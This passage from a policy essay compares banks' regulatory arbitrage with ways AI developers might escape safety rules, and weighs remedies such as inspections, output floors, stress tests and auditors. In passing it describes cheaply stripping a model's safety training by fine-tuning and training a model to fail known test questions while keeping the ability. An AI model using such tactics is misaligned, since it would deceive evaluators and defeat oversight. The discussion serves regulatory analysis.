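The capital the bank needed depended on the type of promise. Under a *credit guarantee*, it had to pay whatever happened to the assets, so supervisors required as much capital as for loans on its own books. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. American supervisors at first required no capital for these, then a tenth of the normal amount from 2004. Under the 2004 rule, a bank with $1 billion of company loans needed $80 million of capital if it held them itself and $8 million if it put them in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

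In practice, the two guarantees protected investors almost equally well. The contracts usually defined default by something that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers who were behind on their payments. Investors who expected a default could wait a few weeks for their paper to mature and be repaid before the assets officially defaulted.

American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. After an accounting change in 2003 that could have put conduits back on their balance sheets, the banks kept the assets off by selling outsiders notes that absorbed the conduits' expected losses. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) cites an estimate that these notes came to about 0.1% of conduit assets.

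The market for this paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Several findings suggest that saving capital was a main reason. Growth stalled in late 2001, when accounting officials began reviewing conduits after the energy company Enron collapsed, and resumed after supervisors confirmed the low capital charge in 2004. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where a conduit saved no capital, did not sponsor any.

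Banks with little equity also used conduits more. Liquidity-guaranteed paper averaged 25% of a bank's equity, and was about 10 percentage points higher when the bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower. Acharya and colleagues found no such link for credit guarantees, which saved no capital, but banks used so few of these that a link would have been hard to detect. The banks' official capital ratios predicted conduit use only weakly, which also fits the gaming explanation, because conduits kept those ratios looking healthy.

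By a rough calculation, a conduit earned its sponsor about 0.1% of assets a year, less than the 0.4% that holding full capital would have cost. The 0.1% figure comes from only two banks that reported their fees, but the gap is wide.

In January 2007, Citigroup had $93 billion of conduit paper, slightly more than its regulatory capital. That August, investors worried about mortgages stopped buying new paper, and the banks had to honour their guarantees. By the end of 2008, investors had been repaid in full on 97.5% of the paper, and none covered by a liquidity guarantee had defaulted. Acharya and colleagues estimated that sponsors would lose $68 billion if the assets lost 5% of their value and $204 billion if they lost 15%, while outside investors would lose at most about $5 billion.

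### Lenders that are not banks

Lending can also move to independent firms that take no deposits and so escape most bank rules. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) reports that these firms' share of new American home mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They gained most where local banks faced the largest increases in regulatory burden, including higher capital requirements and more lawsuits over past mortgages.

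Buchak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the growth to regulation and about 30% to technology, such as online applications. They estimated this split with a model of the mortgage market, so it is less certain than the growth itself. But it suggests that not all growth outside a regulatory perimeter is avoidance, since some of these lenders would have gained customers under any rules.

Company loans moved to nonbanks for similar reasons. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) used confidential American records of syndicated loans from 1993 to 2014 to compare banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so the borrower's health could not explain why only some of them sold. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, especially loans that had stopped performing and carried higher risk weights. Nonbanks held about 23% of a loan on average, and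 their share was 3.25 percentage points higher when the capital of the loan's banks was one standard deviation lower.

A bank short of capital might differ from its rivals in other ways, such as having a more cautious manager. Irani and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected details in the American version of Basel III, which left some banks shorter of capital for reasons unrelated to their company lending. Those banks sold more loans too.

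Unlike a conduit's sponsor, these banks gave up the risk, so their lower capital requirements were justified, and a rule meant only to protect depositors had worked. But in the 2008 crisis, borrowers whose loans were held largely by nonbanks had more trouble renewing them, particularly when the nonbanks depended on funding that could disappear quickly. Irani and colleagues don't conclude that the shift was harmful overall, because nonbanks may also have made credit cheaper or easier to get in normal times.

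### Lending through another country

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found that money from banks in 26 countries tended to flow to places with lighter bank regulation. The effect was stronger where the law protected creditors and property owners well.

Their data show where the borrowers were, but not which office made each loan. The office matters because a German bank that lends to a lightly regulated country from Frankfurt is still subject to German rules. It gains from the lighter rules only if it lends through a subsidiary in that country. *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border syndicated loans* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga, 2019) distinguishes the two cases, using data on which office made each loan and where else the bank had a subsidiary that could have made it.

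They found that banks favoured countries with looser capital rules in every year from 1999 to 2007, but in none from 2008 to 2014. Supervisors may have started watching foreign operations more closely, or subsidiaries in loosely regulated countries may have been unable to keep lending after the crisis.

Only about 2% of cross-border syndicated lending went through subsidiaries in countries with looser capital rules than the parent's, and some of those loans would have gone through the same subsidiaries anyway. Subsidiaries in the borrower's country made 8.9% of all the loans by volume, and 12.7% of those loans were made under looser rules than the parent's. Subsidiaries in a third country made 3.1% of the total, and 30.6% of those loans were made under looser rules.

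### Private credit and the banks behind it

*Private credit*, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, is now the fastest-growing part of the nonbank sector. Fillat, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit*, put it at over $1 trillion in the United States. Most of the funds do not have to publish their holdings, but one type, business development companies, does, which gives a partial view of the sector.

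Much of the money still comes from banks. *Could the Growth of Private Credit Pose a Risk to Financial System Stability?*, a Boston Fed paper, found that bank credit typically funds private credit indirectly. Hill (2026), in *FDIC Sees Surging Growth In Bank Lending To Nonbanks*, reports that American banks' loans to private equity, private credit and other nonbanks reached $1.4 trillion in 2025. Some of the recent increase came from banks reclassifying existing loans under new reporting instructions.

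Suppose a fund owns $100 million of company loans and pays for them with $40 million from investors and $60 million from a bank. If the bank had lent the $60 million to the companies itself, at a risk weight of 100%, it would have needed $4.8 million of capital. Its loan to the fund might qualify for a weight of 20%, which would cut the requirement to $960,000. Part of the reduction is reasonable, because the investors absorb the first $40 million of losses. But in a bad enough recession the bank would lose money on the same companies it had stopped lending to directly.

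Credit lines add a second risk because the bank's exposure can grow when other lenders pull back. A fund that has drawn $20 million of a $60 million line can then ask for the other $40 million. *The Price of Bank Funding Behind Private Credit* (2026), a Federal Reserve paper, therefore tracks both the amounts banks have promised to business development companies and the amounts the companies have drawn.

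First Brands, a car-parts maker, and Tricolor, a car dealer and lender, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 amid allegations of fraud. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) reports that First Brands owed money to several of the largest banks as well as to private credit funds. A year later, the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued private-credit loans (DiMauro, 2026, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*).

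Even so, a fund like the one in the example is less dangerous to its bank than a conduit was, because the fund's investors take the first losses, whereas a conduit's sponsor bore nearly all of its losses. But American regulators have proposed lower minimum risk weights for some securitisations and company loans, which could make financing private credit more attractive to banks, according to experts quoted in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties* (Volkova, 2026).

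### Where AI work could move

AI developers have five comparable ways to move activity outside the rules. For each, the table shows separately whether it happens and whether anyone does it to avoid an AI safety rule.

| Route | Does it happen? | Is avoiding AI safety rules the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a model for internal use | Yes, often | No public evidence |
| Staying below a revenue cutoff | Some well-funded laboratories earn little | Unlikely in the known cases |
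| Splitting the work with affiliates or partners | No known case of a training run split this way | No evidence |
| Modifying another developer's open-weight model | Yes, very often | Little evidence, since low cost explains most of it |
| Training or releasing a model elsewhere | Yes | Good evidence for chip export limits, weak evidence for safety rules |

The EU's rules cover some models that a company uses only internally, but may not cover one used purely for research. California's law covers internal use, and the Hugging Face break-in illustrates why it should.

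Meta has already kept a large model in-house while releasing two smaller ones that learned from it. The large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta described in April 2025, had 288 billion active parameters. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the size of its full data set, that took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Maverick, one of the smaller models, took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting Behemoth's compute. A developer avoiding the EU cutoff would choose the same arrangement, but press reports attributed Behemoth's delay to disappointing performance, and distillation makes a model cheaper to run whatever the law requires.

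A revenue cutoff can miss a well-funded AI laboratory that has done nothing to avoid it. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product, so it would count as small under California's $500 million revenue cutoff. Its founders had announced in June 2024, more than a year before California's law passed, that they would not sell anything before building superintelligence.

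**Affiliates and partners.** California counts affiliates' revenue together, so a developer can't get under its revenue threshold by moving research into a subsidiary. An arrangement between independent companies would be harder to catch. The nearest precedent comes from competition law. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. Britain's competition authority decided that this was a merger it could review, and then cleared it. Microsoft may have had reasons other than avoiding merger review for structuring the deal this way, so the case mainly shows that a regulator with broad enough powers can review a deal whatever its legal form.

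When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing most of that model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, using one graphics chip and less than $200. An outsider who did the same today would use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so the EU would not treat that person as the modified model's provider.

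Modifying a published model resembles using a conduit in that most of the risk comes from the regulated firm's original work. But a bank guaranteed its conduit by contract, so supervisors could find the guarantee in the bank's files and require the bank to hold capital against it. A developer that has published a model has no such contract with the people who modify it, and often doesn't know who they are.

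The clearest case of AI work moving abroad comes from the chip export limits. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre there. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access targets this kind of arrangement. No developer is known to have moved a training run abroad to escape a safety threshold.

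### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have delayed several AI products in the EU, mostly citing privacy or competition law. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, months after its American release, because the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because an EU competition law could require it to open its systems to rivals. It released them in Europe the following spring.

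Meta's case comes closest to involving the compute cutoff. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next image-interpreting models from the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The main problem was reportedly whether privacy law let it train on European users' posts. That same month it released its largest text-only Llama 3 model in Europe, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and so was above the EU's cutoff. The largest image-interpreting model it withheld that autumn was probably below the cutoff, since it was built on a 70-billion-parameter model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

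The AI Act's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025, so these decisions can't show how developers respond to the cutoff now. The companies' stated reasons may also be unreliable. A company that wants looser rules has an interest in blaming them for a delay, and a company that is short of computing capacity may launch in its home market first whatever the rules are elsewhere.

The EU can still regulate a model that its developer withholds from the European market. If the developer clearly excludes that market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. It would then have duties it may be poorly equipped to meet, since it did not train the model.

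Whether withdrawing a model from Europe reduces the risk depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, keeping it out of Europe protects Europeans. But if a model helps criminals break into hospital computers, they can use it against a European hospital from anywhere.

### What keeps developers within reach

A bank could set up a conduit for its loans with lawyers and a few contracts, and nothing physical had to move. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a skilled staff, and few companies have all of these. Renting chips helps only partly, because the $70 million estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

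The other limit is legal. A bank subsidiary's capital rules depend largely on where the subsidiary is, so lending through another country can change them. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trained the model. A developer that moved its data centres to the Gulf would have the same duties unless it also gave up its European customers. If it had revenue of $10 billion a year and a fifth came from Europe, it would lose $2 billion a year to avoid compliance costs of perhaps $20 million, the invented figure used earlier.

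Both limits weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. Even if chip prices did not fall, renting the chips would cost about $2 million instead of $70 million. Many more organisations could then train such a model, including some with no customers in Europe and no assets there to pay a fine from the Commission. Publishing the model online would still count as putting it on the European market, but the rules would be hard to enforce against these developers.

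Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the same efficiency gains also help the largest developers build still more capable models. New dangerous abilities should therefore usually appear first at large, easily identified companies, which would give regulators some time to prepare before smaller developers caught up. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be between six and seven years behind. The gap would be much shorter if the smaller developer could train on the leader's outputs or start from a published model.

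## What supervisors did about gaming, and what carries over to AI

Bank supervisors have inspected banks' models, added second measures of risk, counted related companies together and run their own tests. Most of these remedies reduced one kind of gaming and encouraged another. Several would also work for regulating AI developers, but others depend on a long record of losses, which AI regulators don't have.

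### Inspecting banks' models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began reviewing their internal models in 2016. In 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, inspectors found more than 5,800 problems, about 30% of them serious, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). In models for lending to households and small firms, 95% of the investigations that covered loss given default found at least one serious problem with it, as did 67% of those that covered probability of default.

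The ECB imposed "limitations" on models that understated risk, such as a higher value for one of the model's inputs, until the bank fixed the problem. About three-quarters of its 253 decisions included at least one limitation. The ECB expected the limitations, together with the model changes it approved, to raise risk-weighted assets under the reviewed models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

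The 12% increase doesn't measure gaming. The ECB traced some of the problems to unclear rules and to differences in how national supervisors had interpreted them. It also used limitations mainly to correct underestimates, so an increase was likely even if banks had erred in both directions.

The weakest models covered loans that rarely default, such as those to large companies and other banks. In 96% of the investigations of these models, inspectors found a serious problem with an estimate of default or loss, partly because the banks had so little data. The Basel Committee has since required banks to use standard values for the loss given default on some of these loans instead of their own estimates. AI developers have even less data on catastrophes, which is an argument for letting a regulator set some of the assumptions in their risk assessments.

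Inspections may give banks a new reason to be selective about which portfolios they model. A bank can leave some portfolios on the standardised approach, and as models become more trouble to maintain, it makes more sense to keep them only where they save the most capital. The rules on which portfolios a bank must model were among the topics with the most findings in the ECB's review of general practices.

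### Private auditors for AI

California has turned to private auditors instead of state inspectors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

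Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but those that do may benefit in court, where an audit is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm. An auditor that finds a weak capability test can't impose anything like the ECB's limitations. A regulator with that power could put a model in the higher tier until its developer had tested it properly.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

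Companies that hire their own auditors can replace them. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate them, and could choose whichever agency seemed likely to give the best rating. Many securities with top ratings later failed. SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. A strict auditor could still lose the next contract. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so an auditor that lost one client would have few others to turn to.

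Who pays for oversight matters less than who chooses the overseer. Banks also pay for the ECB's supervision, through compulsory fees, but they can't hire a different supervisor.

An experiment with factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, though rechecking a capability test takes much more skill than rechecking a pollution reading.

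### The output floor and the leverage ratio

Basel III also limits how much a bank can gain from using its own risk estimates, whether or not anyone finds an error in them. The *output floor* stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The *leverage ratio* requires capital equal to at least 3% of the bank's assets and some of its commitments, without risk weights.

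Suppose a bank has €180 billion of assets and no such promises. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard weights and €50 billion under its own models.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own models | 8% × €50 billion | €4.0 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × €180 billion | €5.4 billion |
| Output floor | 8% × 72.5% × €100 billion | €5.8 billion |

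The bank has to meet the highest of the three, €5.8 billion. Lowering its own estimate from €50 billion to €40 billion would save it nothing. A bank whose models gave €90 billion could still gain by lowering that estimate, but only down to €72.5 billion. The floor works equally well against deliberate underreporting and honest error, so a supervisor doesn't have to tell them apart.

The floor also brings back the old incentive to favour risky borrowers, because a bank bound by it depends on the standard weights. The leverage ratio makes this incentive stronger, because it requires the same capital for a government bond and a risky loan. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that large American banks facing a tighter leverage rule moved into riskier securities, although the banks' overall risk did not measurably rise. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang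 found a small, similar shift in Europe, and concluded that the extra capital more than made up for it.

Banks also shrank their balance sheets on reporting days. Many foreign banks reported their leverage only as of the end of each quarter. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from a US market for short-term loans at each quarter-end. Large US banks have to average their assets over the quarter, so they gain much less from shrinking briefly.

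There is little evidence yet on the output floor. The EU introduced it in 2025 at 50% and will not reach 72.5% until 2030.

The largest American banks now calculate their capital requirement in two ways and apply the higher result, as the legal site Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains. In March 2026, regulators proposed a single method for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under the proposal, these banks would stop using internal models for credit and operational risk. They could still use models for trading risk, without Basel's output floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. They would also still have to meet a leverage ratio, as Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) notes.

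This would prevent the kind of underreporting that researchers found in Germany, because the bank would no longer supply the probability of default. But smaller banks could choose whether to join, and joining could lower the requirement for some of them, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). Letting a bank calculate its requirement both ways and keep the lower result has the opposite effect of an output floor. The European Commission gives AI developers a similar choice by accepting either of two methods for estimating training compute.

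### "And" and "or" in AI rules

An AI law could imitate the floor by applying its duties to any developer that crosses any one of several lines. Suppose the lines are 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and $1 billion a year of spending on AI research. If the compute line were the only one, a developer that had planned a run 4% over it would gain by trimming the run, on the invented figures used earlier. But if the developer also spends $1.5 billion a year on research, it would have to cut $500 million of that as well to escape the duties, and escaping them would save it $20 million.

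California's full duties apply only to developers above two cutoffs at once, the structure Nvidia exploited with the H800. A June 2026 draft of the federal FRONTIER Act had the same structure, according to the LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The draft combined a compute cutoff with a revenue cutoff of $50 million for lighter duties and $500 million for heavier ones.

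But an "or" rule covers more companies by mistake. If a compute threshold catches five harmless developers and a spending threshold catches five others, the combined rule catches all ten. LawAI, a think tank, told California's policy group in 2025 that, at least for now, it preferred thresholds that combine compute with other measures over thresholds based on the developer, because compute is clear, measurable and verifiable.

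Tested capability is a third measure, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have a reason not to investigate their models if finding a dangerous ability brought them under the law. A rule triggered by capability would therefore need someone other than the developer to test the models.

### Counting related companies together

New American accounting rules forced banks to bring many conduits back onto their balance sheets from 2010, and regulators then required capital for the assets. Under the new test, a bank had to include a vehicle if it controlled the important decisions and could bear significant losses. Banks could no longer avoid this by selling outsiders a thin slice of notes to absorb the expected losses, as they had done after 2003. Banks now finance a lot of riskier lending through private credit funds, which the test doesn't cover because banks don't control them.

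Regulators can also bring a firm under supervision by name. The Dodd-Frank Act let a council of American regulators do this to nonbank companies whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the council designated four. One of them, GE Capital, responded as a regulator would want by selling more than half its assets, and it got the designation lifted in 2016. The insurer MetLife sued instead, and the judge ruled that the council had not properly considered how likely MetLife was to fail or what the designation would cost it. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated.

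The European Commission has a similar power over AI models below its compute cutoff, and California's November report recommends letting the state stop dangerous systems. Such powers make staying just under a cutoff less useful. But MetLife's victory suggests that a regulator needs published criteria and good evidence before using them, especially against a company that can afford a long lawsuit.

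Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate mainly the company rather than the model. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year.

Their case rests partly on compute becoming harder to define. It is unclear whether a developer should count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or whether all the computation counts as training when a model keeps learning while customers use it. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models. And some dangers don't come from any single model, as when a spy steals a training method, or a capable agent works with a weaker model that knows more about biological weapons.

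Such a law would avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, because the company would report regularly on everything it was training or using. It would also have covered the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, since Anthropic spends far more than $1 billion a year.

A developer could try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could address this with existing tests of common control, including those in banking law, and that any attempt would be obvious because so few companies are involved. A less conspicuous method would be to book research as another expense, such as the cost of serving customers. But American companies can claim tax credits for research, so the developer would have to forgo some credits or explain why it had given two agencies different figures.

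The bigger weakness of a spending threshold is that it exempts some companies that can afford very large training runs. A laboratory with a budget of $500 million could pay the estimated $70 million in chip rental for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and stay exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be too narrow if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that problem.

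*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it might not cover a model that a developer kept for its own use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would cover such models by also requiring tests before internal use. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, since revised, reserved one of its heavier duties, retaining a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, for "very large" developers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

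### Tests set by the supervisor

The Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate large banks' losses in a *stress test*, so a bank can't improve its result by changing its internal estimates. After the first test, in 2009, the Fed told ten of 19 banks to raise a total of about $75 billion.

A bank can still prepare for a test it knows in advance. Before 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy American mortgages, had to tell them in full how its stress test worked. It never updated the test's main estimates, and house prices later fell further than in the test's harshest scenario. Both companies had passed comfortably, but they later needed $191 billion of public money.

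The Fed long kept the details of its stress-test models from banks, partly to prevent gaming. Secrecy also makes it hard for a bank to challenge a mistake, and banking groups sued over it in December 2024. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment.

The closest AI equivalent is in the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations. A common government test would make models easier to compare and take away choices that developers now make, such as the pass mark and how to count refusals. The evaluators would need to keep some questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail just those questions and leave the underlying ability in place.

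Government testing is harder for AI than for banks in one respect. The Fed needs a bank's data and a set of formulas to estimate losses, and bad formulas may make the estimate too high or too low. Poor testing of an AI model, however, nearly always makes the model look less capable than it is. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so an evaluator that gave it only an afternoon would have reported that it couldn't. A developer could then cite an official result as proof that the model was safe. Evaluators would need plenty of computing power and time, and access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

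### Penalties that make honesty pay

Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, calculates what penalties would make a bank report its risk truthfully. In the model, a bank makes an investment that fails with probability ω. Only the bank knows ω, and it reports some figure ω′ to the regulator. The regulator requires capital of K(ω′) and, if the investment fails, imposes a penalty of T(ω′). A bank that cares only about its average result then gets

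1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′)

Reporting the truth is the best choice only if

K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

so that the capital a bank saves by shading its report slightly is equal to the extra penalty it can expect. If the chance of failure is 5%, each €1 saved has to add €20 to the penalty after a failure.

Actual penalties seem too weak. Sizova studied the same 17 banks as Mariathasan and colleagues and found that banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. The United States revised its market-risk rules in 2013 to capture more of the risk. Afterwards, American banks reported 35% less risk and underreported it 50% more. The exact figures are uncertain with so few banks, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which the highest multiplier only cancelled out the gain from underreporting.

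For AI, serious incidents could be the equivalent of failed investments. A regulator would compare each incident with what the developer had written about the model beforehand. Singer and colleagues want government bodies to check companies' risk claims in broadly this way, using incident reports as one source of evidence.

Incidents are rare, though, so a fine that depends on one must be large to deter gaming. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by rating a model too low, and there is a 1% chance that an incident will expose the error. A fine would have to be $2 billion to cancel the gain. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That would be enough if the chance of exposure were at least 5.5%.

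Raising the chance of exposure is probably easier than raising fines into the billions. If independent testers re-examined one model in five and could reliably spot a rating that was too low, a fine of $100 million would be enough to deter gaming. Retesting would also find errors before anyone got hurt.

Very large fines could make developers hide incidents. A regulator can reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident, and a firm reporting deadline makes concealment easier to prove. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the EU's code of practice and California's law both set deadlines that vary with the incident's severity.

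### A Basel III for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, proposes adapting Basel III to the AI systems that developers use internally. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups that could prepare defences. Three numbers would determine how strict a developer's controls had to be: "effective compute-at-risk", the cumulative hours spent attacking the model to find its flaws, and a score for how robustly it is aligned. Faster growth in capabilities would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, much as more risk-weighted assets require more capital.

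This would replace a sharp threshold with something closer to a gradual scale, so every developer would gain a little from improving its numbers. For example, counting testing hours rewards longer testing, whether or not it is better.

Unlike AI safeguards, capital also absorbs a loss whatever the cause, so a bank supervisor can require more of it without knowing whether mortgages or company loans will fail next. Better protection against theft does nothing about a model that misleads its own developer. The Basel Committee could look at decades of defaults when it set its weights, whereas nobody knows how many hours of testing make up for a tenfold increase in compute.

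The reporting part of the proposal depends less on the comparison with bank capital. The paper points out that reviewing models one at a time can miss a risk building up across the industry. If several developers adopted the same flawed training method, each might think the resulting problem was unique to its own models, while a clearinghouse would see the pattern.

### Costs and weak supervisors

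Thorough supervision is slow. The ECB spent about five years on its review, and a five-year review of AI models would mostly cover models no longer in use. Even the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

Running a register of auditors costs the state relatively little. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency estimated the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. For developers, fixed costs would again burden small firms most. Compliance costs of $20 million are 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. Exempting small firms from the most expensive duties makes sense, but each exemption creates another threshold that firms can try to stay under.

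Every added measure is also something to lobby over. American regulators proposed a stricter version of the Basel III rules in 2023. Critics argued that it would make loans more expensive and put American banks at a disadvantage abroad, and the regulators never finalised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The March 2026 package would instead ease requirements for large banks. The Fed approved it six to one, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

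Supervisors need technical staff who can argue with the companies' own experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the American government has too few such people for AI. Supervisors also need some protection from political pressure. The Fed funds itself, and its governors serve 14-year terms. But the three federal AI bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.
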